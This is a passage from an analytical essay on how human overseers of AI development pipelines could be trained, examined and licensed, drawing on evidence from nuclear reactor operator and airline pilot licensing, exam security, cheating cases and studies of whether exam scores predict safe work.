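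These experiments have limits as evidence about overseers. The participants were often students or junior programmers working on small tasks, with little reason to care about the code afterwards. Experienced engineers might understand more of what an agent writes, although they also have far more of it to read. No participant had to decide whether to accept a change, and a reviewer might spot a serious fault without being able to recall the rest of the code. The research is also new. *The Comprehension Gap* cites a survey of 95 earlier experiments on code comprehension, none of which measured how well people understood code they had written themselves.

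The best field evidence that experienced people lose a skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, continued to do some examinations without AI. They found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

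The drop of six percentage points is large, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study was observational, and although the analysis adjusted for some differences between patients, the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time. The study also measured how well doctors worked without the AI, whereas an overseer needs to catch the AI's mistakes, a related skill that may fade at a different rate.

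### What an overseer could practise

Pilots practise flying by hand partly because they may have to take over immediately if the autopilot disconnects. An AI developer whose agents stop working can usually wait, so overseers need hands-on skill mainly to judge the agents' work.

The World Economic Forum piece on the oversight paradox argues that people who oversee AI need structured practice without it, and that the real question is whether they could still do the job alone. That test seems too strict. Air traffic controllers don't have to know how to fly the aircraft they direct, and no engineer could write by hand all the code a group of agents produces in a week. Overseers need enough skill to tell when the agents have gone wrong.

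Overseers could practise diagnosing faults and keeping track of the situation with their AI assistants switched off, since these were the skills that declined most among pilots. This may be more useful than writing some code unaided every month, which is the most literal equivalent of flying by hand. A training-run lead could use the records of an old failed run to find the cause. A reviewer could explain what a recent change does, which other parts of the software rely on it and what would break if it were wrong.

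Overseers could also practise during ordinary work. Airlines expect crews to check the flight computer's calculation of when to begin the descent against a rough one of their own. Similarly, an evaluation lead could write down the score they expect from a new model before seeing the result. If the two differed widely, the lead would look for a contaminated test or a bug, and a record of the predictions would show whether their grasp of the models was slipping.

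The exercises would need some protection against shortcuts. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), programmers read each piece of code and then answered four multiple-choice questions about it without the AI tool. The code stayed on screen, but a time limit of two to three minutes discouraged them from putting off the reading until the quiz. An examiner could quiz reviewers the same way. The faults in the exercises should also vary, since the pilots who had practised with odd instrument readings gained nothing measurable from it.

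The FAA's rule on landings is a better model for enforcing recent practice than a count of hours, because it counts a specific act. The pilots in the NASA study had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year and still had trouble navigating without the computer. A reviewer could likewise approve several hundred changes in a quarter and examine none of them closely. A similar rule for reviewers might require three unaided diagnoses a quarter, with a colleague confirming each one.

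However, practice without AI may not make people better at catching an AI's mistakes, and none of these studies tested whether it does. A developer could find out by randomly assigning half of its reviewers to monthly exercises and comparing the share of planted faults each group caught. By the same calculation as for a new model's code, detecting a difference between 65% and 80% would take about 135 faults per group. One day of exercises a month would take up about 5% of a reviewer's working time, compared with about 17% for a reactor crew that trains one week in six.

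### How often to test

The evidence on forgetting supports frequent practice more clearly than frequent testing. Pilots lost cognitive skills within four months, and the Polish doctors' results fell within about three months. Both findings suggest that overseers should practise diagnosing faults at least once a quarter, which is roughly the interval in the reactor and airline rules. But neither study tested people at several points, so it's unclear whether most of the loss comes in the first month or the fourth.

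The interval between tests determines how long a lapse can go unnoticed. If an overseer's skill falls below the standard at a random moment, an annual test will detect it six months later on average, and a quarterly test six weeks later, assuming the tests are accurate.

Overseers' knowledge also goes out of date when the pipeline changes. Suppose a fraction f of the facts an overseer needs changes each month and the overseer learns none of the new ones. Someone who starts with 90% of the facts will know 90% × (1 − f)^t after t months. At 2% a month, this share falls below 80%, the NRC's pass mark, after about six months. At 5% a month, it does so after a little over two months.

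The model ignores that overseers pick up many changes as they work, which makes these times too short, and that they forget things, which makes them too long. Jacob Krüger and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, surveyed 60 open-source programmers and found that their familiarity with their own code faded over time, in a way that partly fitted the forgetting curves psychologists use. A developer could estimate f by asking its engineers each month which answers in the previous month's examination were now wrong.

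An annual formal test with quarterly exercises seems a reasonable starting point. It resembles the reactor operator's schedule, although the written part might need to be more frequent than every two years. Each exercise would be too short to justify failing anyone. But five planted faults a quarter would add up to 20 a year, and a reviewer who caught them all would have shown a detection rate above 86%. The quarterly results should still be examined separately, because a reviewer who caught every fault in the spring and missed two in the winter may be getting worse.

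## Who sets the examination, and how it is kept honest

Testing overseers every year would take many examiners, and the people best able to write the questions would usually be the candidates' own colleagues. The NRC and the FAA have both dealt with this by giving part of the work to the industries they regulate.

### What nuclear plants do for themselves

Until the mid-1990s, the NRC's staff and contractors wrote and marked the licensing examinations. Under a rule that took effect in October 1999, a plant may write, supervise and mark the written paper, and may draft the tasks and scenarios for the operating test. The NRC reviews this material in advance and orders changes. It also checks the marking, conducts and grades the operating test itself, and decides who gets a licence. A plant can still ask the NRC to write the examination, and the NRC can insist on doing so if it doubts the plant's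 work.

The NRC let plants write their own licensing examinations largely to save money. According to its *Initial Licensed Operator Examination Requirements* (1999), the agency had been spending about $3 million a year on contractors for examinations and related inspections, and it expected budget cuts. In fiscal year 1997, when plants wrote about three-quarters of the examinations, that spending was about $0.5 million. The NRC also thought that plants' training had improved, and that if the plants' experts handled technical accuracy, its own examiners could concentrate on whether the questions tested understanding.

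Two of the five commissioners voted against the rule. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999), Chairman Shirley Jackson objected that the costs would simply move to the plants, which already paid for the examinations through fees. She also objected that the staff had put the budget ahead of safety. Commissioner Nils Diaz argued that without large savings, only an improvement in safety could justify the change, and that nobody had shown one.

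Some of the strongest criticism came from the NRC's own examiners, who warned that plants could teach to the examination or avoid subjects that candidates found hard. Two of them reported that some plant staff had openly admitted they would write the easiest examination they could. One also pointed out that training managers would look like poor trainers if candidates failed, but would get a bad report from the NRC if the examination was too easy. The NRC agreed that the change reduced the examiners' independence and might create a conflict of interest, but judged its safeguards adequate.

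The evidence came from 102 examinations that plants wrote in a trial between October 1995 and June 1998. The pass rate was slightly lower than in 1995, when the NRC prepared every examination, so the plants' examinations were evidently not much easier. But the NRC had corrected nearly all of the drafts first. The average written paper needed 10 to 20 changes, about as many as contractors' papers often needed. In 1997 about a fifth of the examinations took much more of the examiners' time than expected.

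The plants didn't improve much with practice either. Of the 17 that had written more than one examination by late 1997, about half kept up or raised their standard, and the others got worse. One utility employee blamed the time between examinations, which could be 18 to 24 months. The trial therefore supports letting plants write drafts for an outside examiner to correct, but gives no reason to think they could manage without one.

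### Private examiners and airline check pilots

The FAA delegates more of the performance testing than the NRC does. It authorises private individuals, called designated pilot examiners, to give practical tests for a fee paid by the applicant. At airlines, designated examiners on the airline's own staff can test pilots for type ratings, and FAA-approved check pilots give the recurrent checks. Every two years, an FAA inspector or a designated examiner must watch each check pilot conduct a check, and the examiner may work for the same airline.

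An undated column on AVweb, an aviation news site, gives one designated examiner's view of the system. He tested pilots on vintage aircraft and thought the FAA delegated the work because it lacked the people, money, desire or expertise to do it. He expected the market to weed out bad examiners because applicants would stop hiring them.

Applicants might also stop hiring strict examiners. The columnist had met pilots who complained when he asked for required manoeuvres that other examiners skipped, and had heard that nobody in one part of the country was simulating an engine failure at the point where a crew must continue the take-off. These stories are second-hand, so they don't show how common the problem was. He also suspected that government inspectors skipped items more often than private examiners did, and said at least two inspectors had gone to prison for it.

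### Keeping the questions secret

Plant staff must sign a security agreement before they learn what is in a reactor operator examination and again when it is over. In between, they may not teach or coach the candidates, sign off their on-the-job training or mark their quizzes. They may run the simulator for a training session if someone else chooses the exercise and gives the feedback. The NRC also forbids hints about which collection of old questions to study.

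The rule was stricter during the trial, when instructors could not write questions on subjects they had taught the candidates. Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield argued that the restriction achieved little, because instructors prepare courses together and their colleagues know the material just as well. Under the final rule, instructors may write questions on anything, as long as they stop teaching the candidates once they start work on the examination. This prevents them from teaching the questions, but not from writing questions about what they have already taught. The random draw of topics reduces that risk, especially now that the NRC prepares the written examination's outline for plants that write their own examinations.

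Candidates could also learn about a test from the simulator. Many simulators save snapshots as often as every minute, keep lists of the faults that an instructor has loaded, or copy the control panels to screens elsewhere in the building. The NRC expects plants to secure all of these after trying out a scenario.

An examination counts as compromised if something affected its fairness, or would have if nobody had noticed, whether or not anyone intended it. The NRC can then cancel the examination, throw out the results or reconsider licences it has already issued. In 1999 the agency acknowledged that security incidents might become more frequent when plants wrote the examinations.

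### Questions that candidates have seen before

The NRC limits the reuse of old questions because candidates who know where the questions will come from will study only that collection, and the examination then tests only recognition. The agency still allows some reuse because good questions are expensive to write.

The limit for senior operators who only supervise fuel handling shows how much this matters. Their written paper has 40 questions, of which up to 30 can come unchanged from a question bank. At least four must be new, and the other six must be new or significantly modified. Suppose that a candidate has memorised the whole bank, knows nothing else, and guesses blindly among four options on the other ten questions. The candidate needs 32 correct answers to pass, and so only two lucky guesses. The chance of getting at least two is

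1 − 0.75^10 − 10 × 0.25 × 0.75^9 ≈ 76%.

Few candidates could do this in practice, because a large bank covers much of the job and memorising it would teach them a lot. They would also have to pass an operating test. But the calculation shows that a 75% limit protects the written paper only if the bank is large. The NRC's *NUREG-1021, Supplement I Pilot Information* describes a much less predictable paper, with 25 reused questions, two modified ones and 73 new ones. Someone who had memorised only the reused questions and guessed the rest would average about 44%, assuming the modified questions were no easier to guess than the new ones.

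At a 1999 meeting, NRC staff acknowledged that trying to prevent reuse by making plants track every question they used throughout a training programme had placed an unnecessary burden on the plants.

### Cheating

In 1981 the NRC discovered that two senior operators at Three Mile Island had cheated on licensing examinations that April. The 1979 accident had not damaged their reactor, and the owner wanted to restart it. The NRC tested the operators again, and a licensing board reopened its hearings on the restart.

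The US Navy announced in August 2014 that it was expelling at least 34 sailors for cheating at its nuclear training site in South Carolina. They had shared the answers to a written test for people who supervise a reactor plant, and investigators found that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years. In June 2020, Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 pilots had not sat their examinations themselves. The authorities later cleared many of them but cancelled dozens of licences.

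All three examinations belonged to government bodies, so keeping an examination out of an employer's hands doesn't make it secure. The cheating was on written tests, where sharing answers or sending a substitute is easier than when an examiner is watching one candidate work. But an examiner who skips manoeuvres can make a performance test just as worthless.

### The Vogtle case

Sometimes the examiner treats a candidate unfairly. *Commendable Effort* (Lochbaum 2015) describes the case of Charlissa Smith, who applied for a senior operator's licence at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In 2011 she was one of six candidates who passed the operating test but failed the written paper. Candidates in that position can ask the NRC to excuse them from the part they have passed. The company made that request for the other five, but not for Smith, because the NRC had discouraged it in her case. She retook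 both parts in 2012, passing the written paper but failing the operating test.

The NRC's staff rejected her appeal, so she took the case to the agency's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board. After a two-day hearing with 12 witnesses, the board ruled in March 2014 that the staff had scored her more strictly than other applicants in her class. It called this "arbitrary, and an abuse of discretion", found that she would have passed under the usual scoring, and told the NRC to license her.

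The NRC then reviewed its methods, although the board hadn't asked it to. In November 2014 a team from headquarters and all four regional offices made 23 recommendations on consistent grading, excusing candidates from parts they had passed, appeals and the make-up of examination teams. The NRC adopted 22 of them, three with small changes, and dealt with the remaining one separately. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC reorganization update* (2026) describes a plan to put the four regional offices and operator licensing under one new office, partly to make the regions' work more consistent.

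Smith's case suggests that independent examiners need someone to check them and candidates need a real right of appeal. An appeal that took as long as hers would be of little use to an AI overseer, whose pipeline might have changed completely by the time it was decided.

### Finding examiners for AI

Examiners of AI overseers might not need to know the pipeline quite as well as its builders. The NRC warns reactor candidates that their examiner may not be familiar with the plant and may need help to follow its safety rules. The examiner can still judge the candidate because the plant has detailed procedures and its staff have tried out each task beforehand. An experienced machine-learning engineer could probably judge candidates at an AI developer with documentation of similar quality. If the documentation was out of date, the examiner would have to rely on the candidate's colleagues for the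 right answers.

The work would not require very many examiners. If five developers each held one examination a year for each of the four overseer jobs, there would be 20 examinations a year. NRC examiners took about 170 hours to review a plant's draft in the 1990s. At that rate, reviewing 20 drafts would take 3,400 hours, or about two people working full-time. In 1999 the NRC estimated that a plant took about 500 hours to prepare an examination, so writing all 20 would take 10,000 hours, or about six people, and more at the agency's higher current estimate. Conducting the performance tests would add to this work, since each candidate would need an examiner's attention.

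Recruiting even ten such people could be hard, because most people with recent experience of large training runs work for the developers. Many who have left still own shares in their former employers and would have to sell them to be independent.

Small teams also make the NRC's safeguards harder to copy. If eight people understand a training pipeline and five of them are candidates, only three can write the questions, and those three may not train the candidates once they have started writing. The NRC also discourages plants from trying out an examination on candidates' supervisors or co-workers, which might leave a developer with nobody to test the questions on.

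Trade secrets are another obstacle. The NRC withholds a plant's examination from the public only until the candidates have taken it, so outsiders can later see how hard it was. Publishing an examination for AI overseers could be riskier, because a good question about how a developer filters its data might reveal something valuable to competitors. Examiners could sign confidentiality agreements, but then the public would have to trust them about how hard the examination was. One compromise would be to publish each examination when the developer retires the pipeline it covers.

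### AI in the examination room

A candidate with a phone could ask an AI system to answer most of a multiple-choice exam. This is easy to prevent in a supervised exam. The NRC already bans phones and other communication devices from its written exam and makes candidates erase the memories of programmable calculators. An unsupervised exam that candidates took at their desks, like many companies' compliance tests, would show almost nothing about what they know.

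The performance test is less straightforward. Reactor candidates may use the references they have at work, and by the same rule AI overseers would use their AI tools. Banning the tools would make the test less like the job, but allowing them could hide how little a candidate understands without them. Examiners could avoid both problems by allowing the tools during the test and asking questions without them afterwards, as in the practice exercises.

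AI also makes the examination harder to keep secret. If examiners use a model to draft questions, and candidates ask the same model for practice questions, the two sets may be very similar. The developer's AI agents may also be able to find a draft examination in its internal files. The NRC recommends extra security when a plant keeps examination material on a network that candidates can reach. An AI developer would also need to keep this material away from its agents and out of the data it uses to train new models.

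### Government, industry or evaluators inside the company

A government examiner could refuse a licence, and a developer couldn't dismiss the examiner for being too strict. The NRC charges plants for the time its examiners spend on draft examinations, and AI developers could likewise be charged without choosing their examiners. But a government agency might struggle to match the developers' salaries, and a budget cut could push it to delegate the work, as happened at the NRC. The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit people able to test advanced models, although it doesn't license the people in charge of them.

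An industry body could draw on the developers' own staff. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities set up after the Three Mile Island accident, borrows experienced people from one plant to evaluate another. AI developers would be much less willing than utilities are to let a competitor's engineers study their pipelines. So such a body would be better suited to writing the part of the examination that doesn't involve secrets, such as the statistics of testing, and to keeping a large shared question bank.

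Evaluators working inside a company would have the best chance of knowing its current pipeline. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators inside AI developers, and Anthropic committed to having them. ANI's "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development..." reported the same month that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match the commitment. Later in September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor. The Associated Press described the accord as voluntary in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (September 2026).

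These promises are recent, and the evaluators would have to examine staff on top of their existing work. They would also work every day beside the people they had to pass or fail. The NRC faces a similar risk with the resident inspectors it stations at nuclear plants, and has long limited how many years they can stay at one site. Its licensing examiners generally come from the regional offices instead.

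AI developers could divide the work in the same way. Internal evaluators could check that the questions were accurate and that the developer had disclosed every important change to the pipeline. Outside examiners could then conduct the performance tests and decide who passed. Neither group would be very independent if the developer could end its contract after a run of failures, so someone else would need to appoint both groups and control their pay.

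## Whether passing predicts safe work

Even an honest examination with independent examiners may not identify the people who will do the job well. Predictive validity is how well examination results predict later job performance. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, which is 0 when results and performance are unrelated and 1 when one predicts the other perfectly. Content validity, which the NRC works hard to achieve, is a good reason to expect some correlation, but it can't show how large that correlation is.

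### Why it is hard to find out

The best test of an examination would be to let everyone do the job, including those who failed, and compare their performance. The US Army Air Forces came close to this in the Second World War, when they sent just over 1,000 applicants to pilot training regardless of their scores on the selection tests. According to Robert Thorndike's *Personnel Selection* (1949), the combined score had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training. Among the 136 trainees who would have met the stricter entry standard in force late in the war, the correlation was only 0.18. A researcher who saw only those 136 would have concluded that the tests hardly worked, because the data would have left out the people the tests were meant to exclude.

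No regulator would let people who failed the licensing exam run a reactor or captain an airliner for the sake of a study. Few reactor candidates fail anyway. According to the NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024), 2.9% of applicants failed between April 2022 and June 2024. At that rate, about 26 of the 883 people examined in the last two years of that period would have failed, and they could try again after two months.

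Researchers could still ask whether people who passed easily do better than people who barely passed, but they would need enough mistakes to compare the two groups. According to NucNet, a nuclear news agency, the NRC placed 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top performance category for 2025 and the other five in the second. If operators who scored in the lower half caused twice as many serious events as those in the upper half, researchers would need about 70 events to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one event a year, collecting them would take about 70 years.

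Reactor operators' training, equipment and procedures changed along with their licensing examination after the Three Mile Island accident. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations within nine months of the accident and a national academy to accredit training in 1985, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. Plants also bought simulators and rewrote their emergency procedures while the NRC was rebuilding its examination. If operators make fewer mistakes now, any of these changes could be the reason.

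### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a pressure relief valve in the cooling system of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, opened as it should and then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Coolant escaped for more than two hours.

The emergency pumps started automatically, but the water level in the pressuriser was rising, and the operators had been trained not to let that vessel fill completely. So they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered and severely damaged. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

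The operators at Three Mile Island had passed their licensing examinations, and the plant's training met the NRC's standard. Its candidates had scored above the national average on the NRC's examinations and operating tests. The presidential commission that investigated the accident nevertheless found their training inadequate, with too little emphasis on the principles of reactor safety. The simulator they trained on couldn't show the water level in the pressuriser rising while coolant pressure fell, as happened in the accident. Their simulator training also didn't cover accidents in which several things failed at once.

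The commission also criticised the examination because candidates could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass on their average score. It thought the NRC might be perpetuating mediocrity, since the plant's owner tended to treat a pass as proof of satisfactory training. It recommended that candidates be required to pass every part.

The accident at Three Mile Island can't by itself establish whether scores predict performance, and the operators were not its only cause. More than 100 alarms went off early on, and the emergency procedures were poor. Operators at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, had made much the same mistake in 1977, when they interfered with the emergency pumps after a valve stuck open, and nobody passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island. The repeated mistake suggests a gap in what the whole industry taught. An examination can rank candidates accurately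 and still miss a gap that all of them share, particularly if the people who write the questions share it too.

### Scores and supervisors' ratings

In 1980 the NRC commissioned an independent study of operator licensing, which included a direct test of whether examination scores predicted performance on the job. Davis, Mazour and Zaret (1981), in *Analysis, Conclusions, and Recommendations Concerning Operator Licensing*, collected the records of 196 reactor operators and senior operators at seven sites. A supervisor at each site rated each operator's work as above average, average or below average. They then compared these ratings with the operators' licensing examination scores.

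Licensing examination scores had no statistically significant relationship with job performance ratings for either licence. The largest correlation was 0.29, for the part of the reactor operator paper on safety and emergency systems. Requalification examination scores predicted the ratings no better. Among reactor operators, experience predicted the ratings better than scores did. Those with above-average ratings had held the job for 4.2 years on average, compared with 2.5 years for those with below-average ratings.

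The data from Davis and colleagues are too weak to support their conclusion that the written examinations appeared to have no relationship to job performance. The correlation of 0.29 is based on 23 reactor operators rated below average and 17 rated above average. If all 40 had scores on record, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.55, so the true correlation could be anything from zero to quite strong. The result on experience is also open to doubt, because supervisors may think better of people they have known longer. The researchers made more than 20 such comparisons of background and performance, and about one would look significant by chance.

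The study also evaluated an examination that the NRC has since replaced. The old operating test required only a reactor start-up, and the researchers thought the written papers didn't probe deeply enough. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with the present examination.

In the 1980s, the NRC planned to find out whether it could identify measures of operators' job performance and use them to assess how well the licensing examination predicted that performance. The agency closed the item in 1987 by issuing a supplement to its K/A catalogue, which contains no data on how operators perform.

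Much of the NRC's later work has also been about content. *Assessment of Specialized Educational Programs for Licensed Nuclear Reactor Operators* (1986), by Melber, Saari and colleagues, measured how much of the job's academic knowledge eight college programmes for operators covered. Coverage ranged from about 15% to 65%. The study didn't compare the graduates' work. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026), guidance for staff who review examinations at new types of plant, asks for a document that matches each task, and each item of knowledge or ability, to a way of testing it.

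According to *Novices as models of expert operators*, a paper on the NRC's research simulators, limited access to trained operators makes it difficult to collect a large enough sample. The NRC and the University of Central Florida have used college students as stand-ins. Students may be suitable for comparing control-room designs, but they can't show whether a licensing score predicts how a licensed operator will work.

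### The NRC's review of its revised examination

The most recent large data set comes from the NRC's review of the examination it has used since March 2022. Each plant's own exam now includes fundamentals questions, which replace a separate test that the agency discontinued in September 2021. In August 2023, the agency extended the review to cover what both applicants and licensed operators know about fundamentals, in response to a formal staff dissent (a "differing professional opinion").

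Between April 2022 and September 2023, 625 applicants took 56 of the new examinations and answered an average of 87.5% of the fundamentals questions correctly. Those who had taken the old test averaged 88%, and those who hadn't averaged 86%. The difference in favour of those who had taken it was not statistically significant (p = 0.117, 95% confidence interval roughly −0.5 to 4.5 points). Dropping the test evidently did no great immediate harm to applicants' scores, but 72% of the applicants had taken it, so the effects may take longer to appear.

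These scores are a poor measure of individuals because a typical paper had only about seven fundamentals questions. If every applicant knew the material equally well and every question was equally hard, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The actual figure was 14, so most of the difference between applicants' scores could be chance, in which case the scores can't predict much.

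NRC staff also found flaws in nine of the 96 fundamentals questions they reviewed from 14 examinations. One question asked what a temperature sensor would display if its circuit broke. It came from the old test's question bank and was based on a simpler circuit than the plant's, so the plant's sensors would have responded differently.

The same audit found two critical tasks in the simulator tests that nobody could fail. In one, the crew had to act before completing a certain step in the emergency procedure, but the scenario didn't let them complete that step until they had acted. In six other cases, the time limit for a critical task had no clear basis. The NRC plans to state in its manual that it must be possible to fail a critical task.

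Under the revised rules, 97.5% of applicants passed the written examination and 99.7% passed the operating test, almost the same as before. The operating test most resembles the job, but only about three in every 1,000 applicants fail it, so pass or fail results could hardly show a measurable relationship with safe work. The detailed grades might, if the NRC compared them with later performance.

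The high pass rate also makes it hard to judge changes in who may apply. Since 2022, plants have been able to put forward people with degrees in subjects such as nursing or mathematics for the senior licence, and all 15 such applicants in the review passed. With a pass rate of 97.1%, all 15 would pass 64% of the time. Even if they were three times as likely to fail as other applicants, all 15 would pass about a quarter of the time.

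The review did look for evidence from the plants. Of 1,169 inspection findings between 2021 and 2023, the NRC linked 19 to training and attributed none of those to weak knowledge of fundamentals. It found one relevant event, in December 2022, when a crew starting up a reactor withdrew the control rods too far and exceeded the plant's limit on how fast power could rise. The NRC had licensed the whole crew under the old rules. It recorded the event as evidence about continuing training and didn't compare the operators' old exam scores with those of other crews.

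The agency will collect data on fundamentals until September 2027. In April 2025, staff expected to finish the final report by the end of 2027 and publish a draft of the revised manual by June 2028, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, which audits the agency. The further data should show whether newer applicants know less about fundamentals than earlier ones did, but probably not whether applicants who know more become safer operators, because the review doesn't follow individuals from the examination into their jobs.

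### How far examiners agree

An examination can't predict performance well if the result depends on who marks it. Each reactor candidate normally has a single examiner on the operating test, so there is no second grade to compare. The agency reviewed all 11 critical errors that examiners had recorded in 75 operating tests. In one case, an examiner had combined several mistakes into a single critical error, contrary to the manual, and the applicant's scores should have been lower. The review shows that the examiners mostly followed the rules, but not whether two of them would have noticed the same mistakes.

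Airline researchers have tested agreement more directly. Paul O'Connor, Hans-Juergen Hoermann and colleagues (2002), in *Developing a Method for Evaluating Crew Resource Management Skills*, asked 105 instructors from European airlines to rate pilots' teamwork and decisions in eight filmed scenarios. About 80% of the instructors were consistent in their ratings. On a five-point scale, the ratings were on average less than one point from the rating that training experts had agreed on. But one point can separate a pass from a fail, and the instructors all watched the same films. In a real check, examiners also differ in which problems they introduce and what they happen to be looking at.

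The effect of such disagreement is easy to calculate. The correlation that a researcher observes is roughly

true correlation × √(reliability of the examination × reliability of the performance measure),

where reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same person. In *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings* (1996), Chockalingam Viswesvaran, Deniz Ones and Frank Schmidt found that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker have an average correlation of only 0.52. If the reliability of an examination is 0.6 and its true correlation with performance is 0.5, a researcher who relied on supervisors' ratings would see a correlation of about 0.28. That is almost exactly the largest value that Davis and colleagues found and dismissed.

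### Colgan Air Flight 3407

On 12 February 2009, the pilots of Colgan Air Flight 3407, a regional flight from Newark to Buffalo, failed to notice that their aircraft was slowing too much as they prepared to land. The control column began to shake, a warning that the aircraft was close to a stall. The captain should have lowered the nose, but he pulled the column back. The aircraft stalled and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

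The captain had failed three flight tests for earlier certificates and ratings before Colgan hired him, and two more checks while he worked there. He retook and passed them all, and qualified on the aircraft type about three months before the crash. Colgan knew of only one of the three earlier failures because he had left the other two off his job application. In its 2010 report, the National Transportation Safety Board criticised the airline for not addressing his difficulties. It also found that the usual training, in which pilots practised recovering at the first sign of a stall, had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected stall.

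Many pilots who fail a check go on to have safe careers, though the captain's record seems a clear warning in hindsight. *USA Today* found in June 2009 that in eight of the previous nine serious accidents at regional airlines, at least one pilot had failed two or more tests. The same was true in only one of ten at major airlines and large cargo carriers.

How strongly this suggests that repeated failures predict accidents depends on how common such records were among regional pilots who never crashed. If a fifth of them had failed at least two tests, 36% of two-pilot crews would include such a pilot, and we would expect about three of the nine accidents to involve one of those crews. The actual eight would then be strong evidence. If half of them had failed at least two, we would expect about seven, and eight would be very weak evidence.

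Congress responded to the crash with a law in August 2010. First officers, who could previously fly for an airline with a commercial certificate and about 250 flight hours, now need an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours. This is the best-known change, but both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500 hours. Other changes addressed what went wrong more directly. Airlines must now use simulators to train pilots to recover from full stalls, and they must track pilots who repeatedly fail checks and give them extra training.

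The law also required the FAA to build a database of pilots' records, including failed tests, for airlines to check before hiring. The FAA didn't issue the final rule until 2021. In February 2019, an Atlas Air cargo jet crashed in Texas, killing all three people on board. The first officer had reacted incorrectly when the aircraft entered the wrong automatic mode. He had concealed training failures at earlier employers, and the safety board listed the database's delay as a contributing factor.

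Airlines and the FAA now treat a history of failures as useful information even after a pilot has passed every retest. This seems sensible because someone who needs several attempts is more likely to be near the borderline, where luck matters most, than someone who passes the first time. A certificate that records only the final pass does not show this difference.

### Evidence from medicine

Medicine allows a much better test of whether exam scores predict safe work, because it has many doctors and many patient deaths. *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates* (Norcini et al., 2014) covers 60,958 hospital stays for heart attacks and heart failure in Pennsylvania. The 2,525 doctors in charge had trained abroad and passed the American licensing examinations. After adjustment for how ill the patients were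 and for differences between doctors and hospitals, each extra 20 points on the clinical knowledge exam, about one standard deviation, was associated with a 4% lower risk of death.

The difference is relative, so if 5% of patients would otherwise die, 4.8% would die under a doctor who scored 20 points higher, or one fewer death in every 500 patients. That matters across a whole health system, but nobody could detect it by watching one doctor.

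Practical tests also seem to predict some later problems at work. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities* (2007), Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues followed 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec who had taken a test with simulated patients. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had about 38% more complaints that the authorities upheld.

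Both studies are observational. Better students may get better jobs with better colleagues, and adjusting for the hospital removes only part of that advantage. The studies also don't show that having a licensing examination makes patients safer. In a 2016 review of licensing examinations in developed countries, Julian Archer and colleagues found strong opinions on that question but little good evidence. Still, the two studies show that a well-designed examination can partly predict the quality of later work, even among people who passed. Reactor and airline examinations may do the same, but the research to show it is missing.

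### Checking the prediction for AI overseers

Whether passing predicts safe work might be easier to check for some AI overseers than for reactor operators. A reviewer of AI-written code makes many decisions a week, and the developer can plant faults and count how many the reviewer catches, without waiting for an accident. Researchers would need about 85 reviewers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 between examination scores and catch rates. Reviewers who failed the examination could keep working during the study if a colleague also checked each change, so the data would include people the examination would normally exclude.

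A single developer might not have 85 suitable reviewers, in which case several developers would have to use a similar examination. The study would also have to be quick, because changing the pipeline halfway through could alter what the catch rates mean. Like any test with planted faults, it would cover only known kinds of fault.

Release approvers have no comparable shortcut. They make few decisions, and a bad one may do no visible harm for months, or ever. An examination might predict good judgement, but nobody could expect to confirm that from the approvers' records.

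### What a pass can be claimed to show

The NRC can reasonably claim that someone who passed knew most of a fair sample of what the job requires for safety and handled a set of simulated emergencies to a defined standard. The FAA can claim much the same about pilots, with more emphasis on handling the aircraft. Both claims describe performance only at the time of the examination, and they are stronger for people who passed comfortably on the first attempt.

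Serious accidents are rare among the people both agencies license. This is evidence that the whole system of training, examinations, procedures, equipment and colleagues works, but nobody has measured how much the examination contributes. Keeping out the worst candidates plausibly prevents some accidents, and evidence from medicine slightly supports this. But neither agency has good data showing that an operator who scored 95% is safer than one who scored 81%, or how much passing reduces the chance of a mistake.

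## Authority and staffing: what a licence holder can actually do

Someone can understand a system thoroughly and still have no say in how it runs. Manheim and Homewood quote research on company boards that defines control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". An examination can't give anyone that capacity. In nuclear power and aviation, licence holders get it from the rules on what they may do and when they must be present.

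### Powers and duties in the control room

Only licence holders may work a reactor's controls. Under the NRC's *§ 50.54 Conditions of licenses*, anyone who uses other equipment that can affect the reactor's power needs the consent of the licensed operator at the controls. Whenever the reactor is running, an operator must be at the controls and a senior operator must be in the control room. While workers move fuel in the core, a senior operator must supervise them directly and have no other duties.

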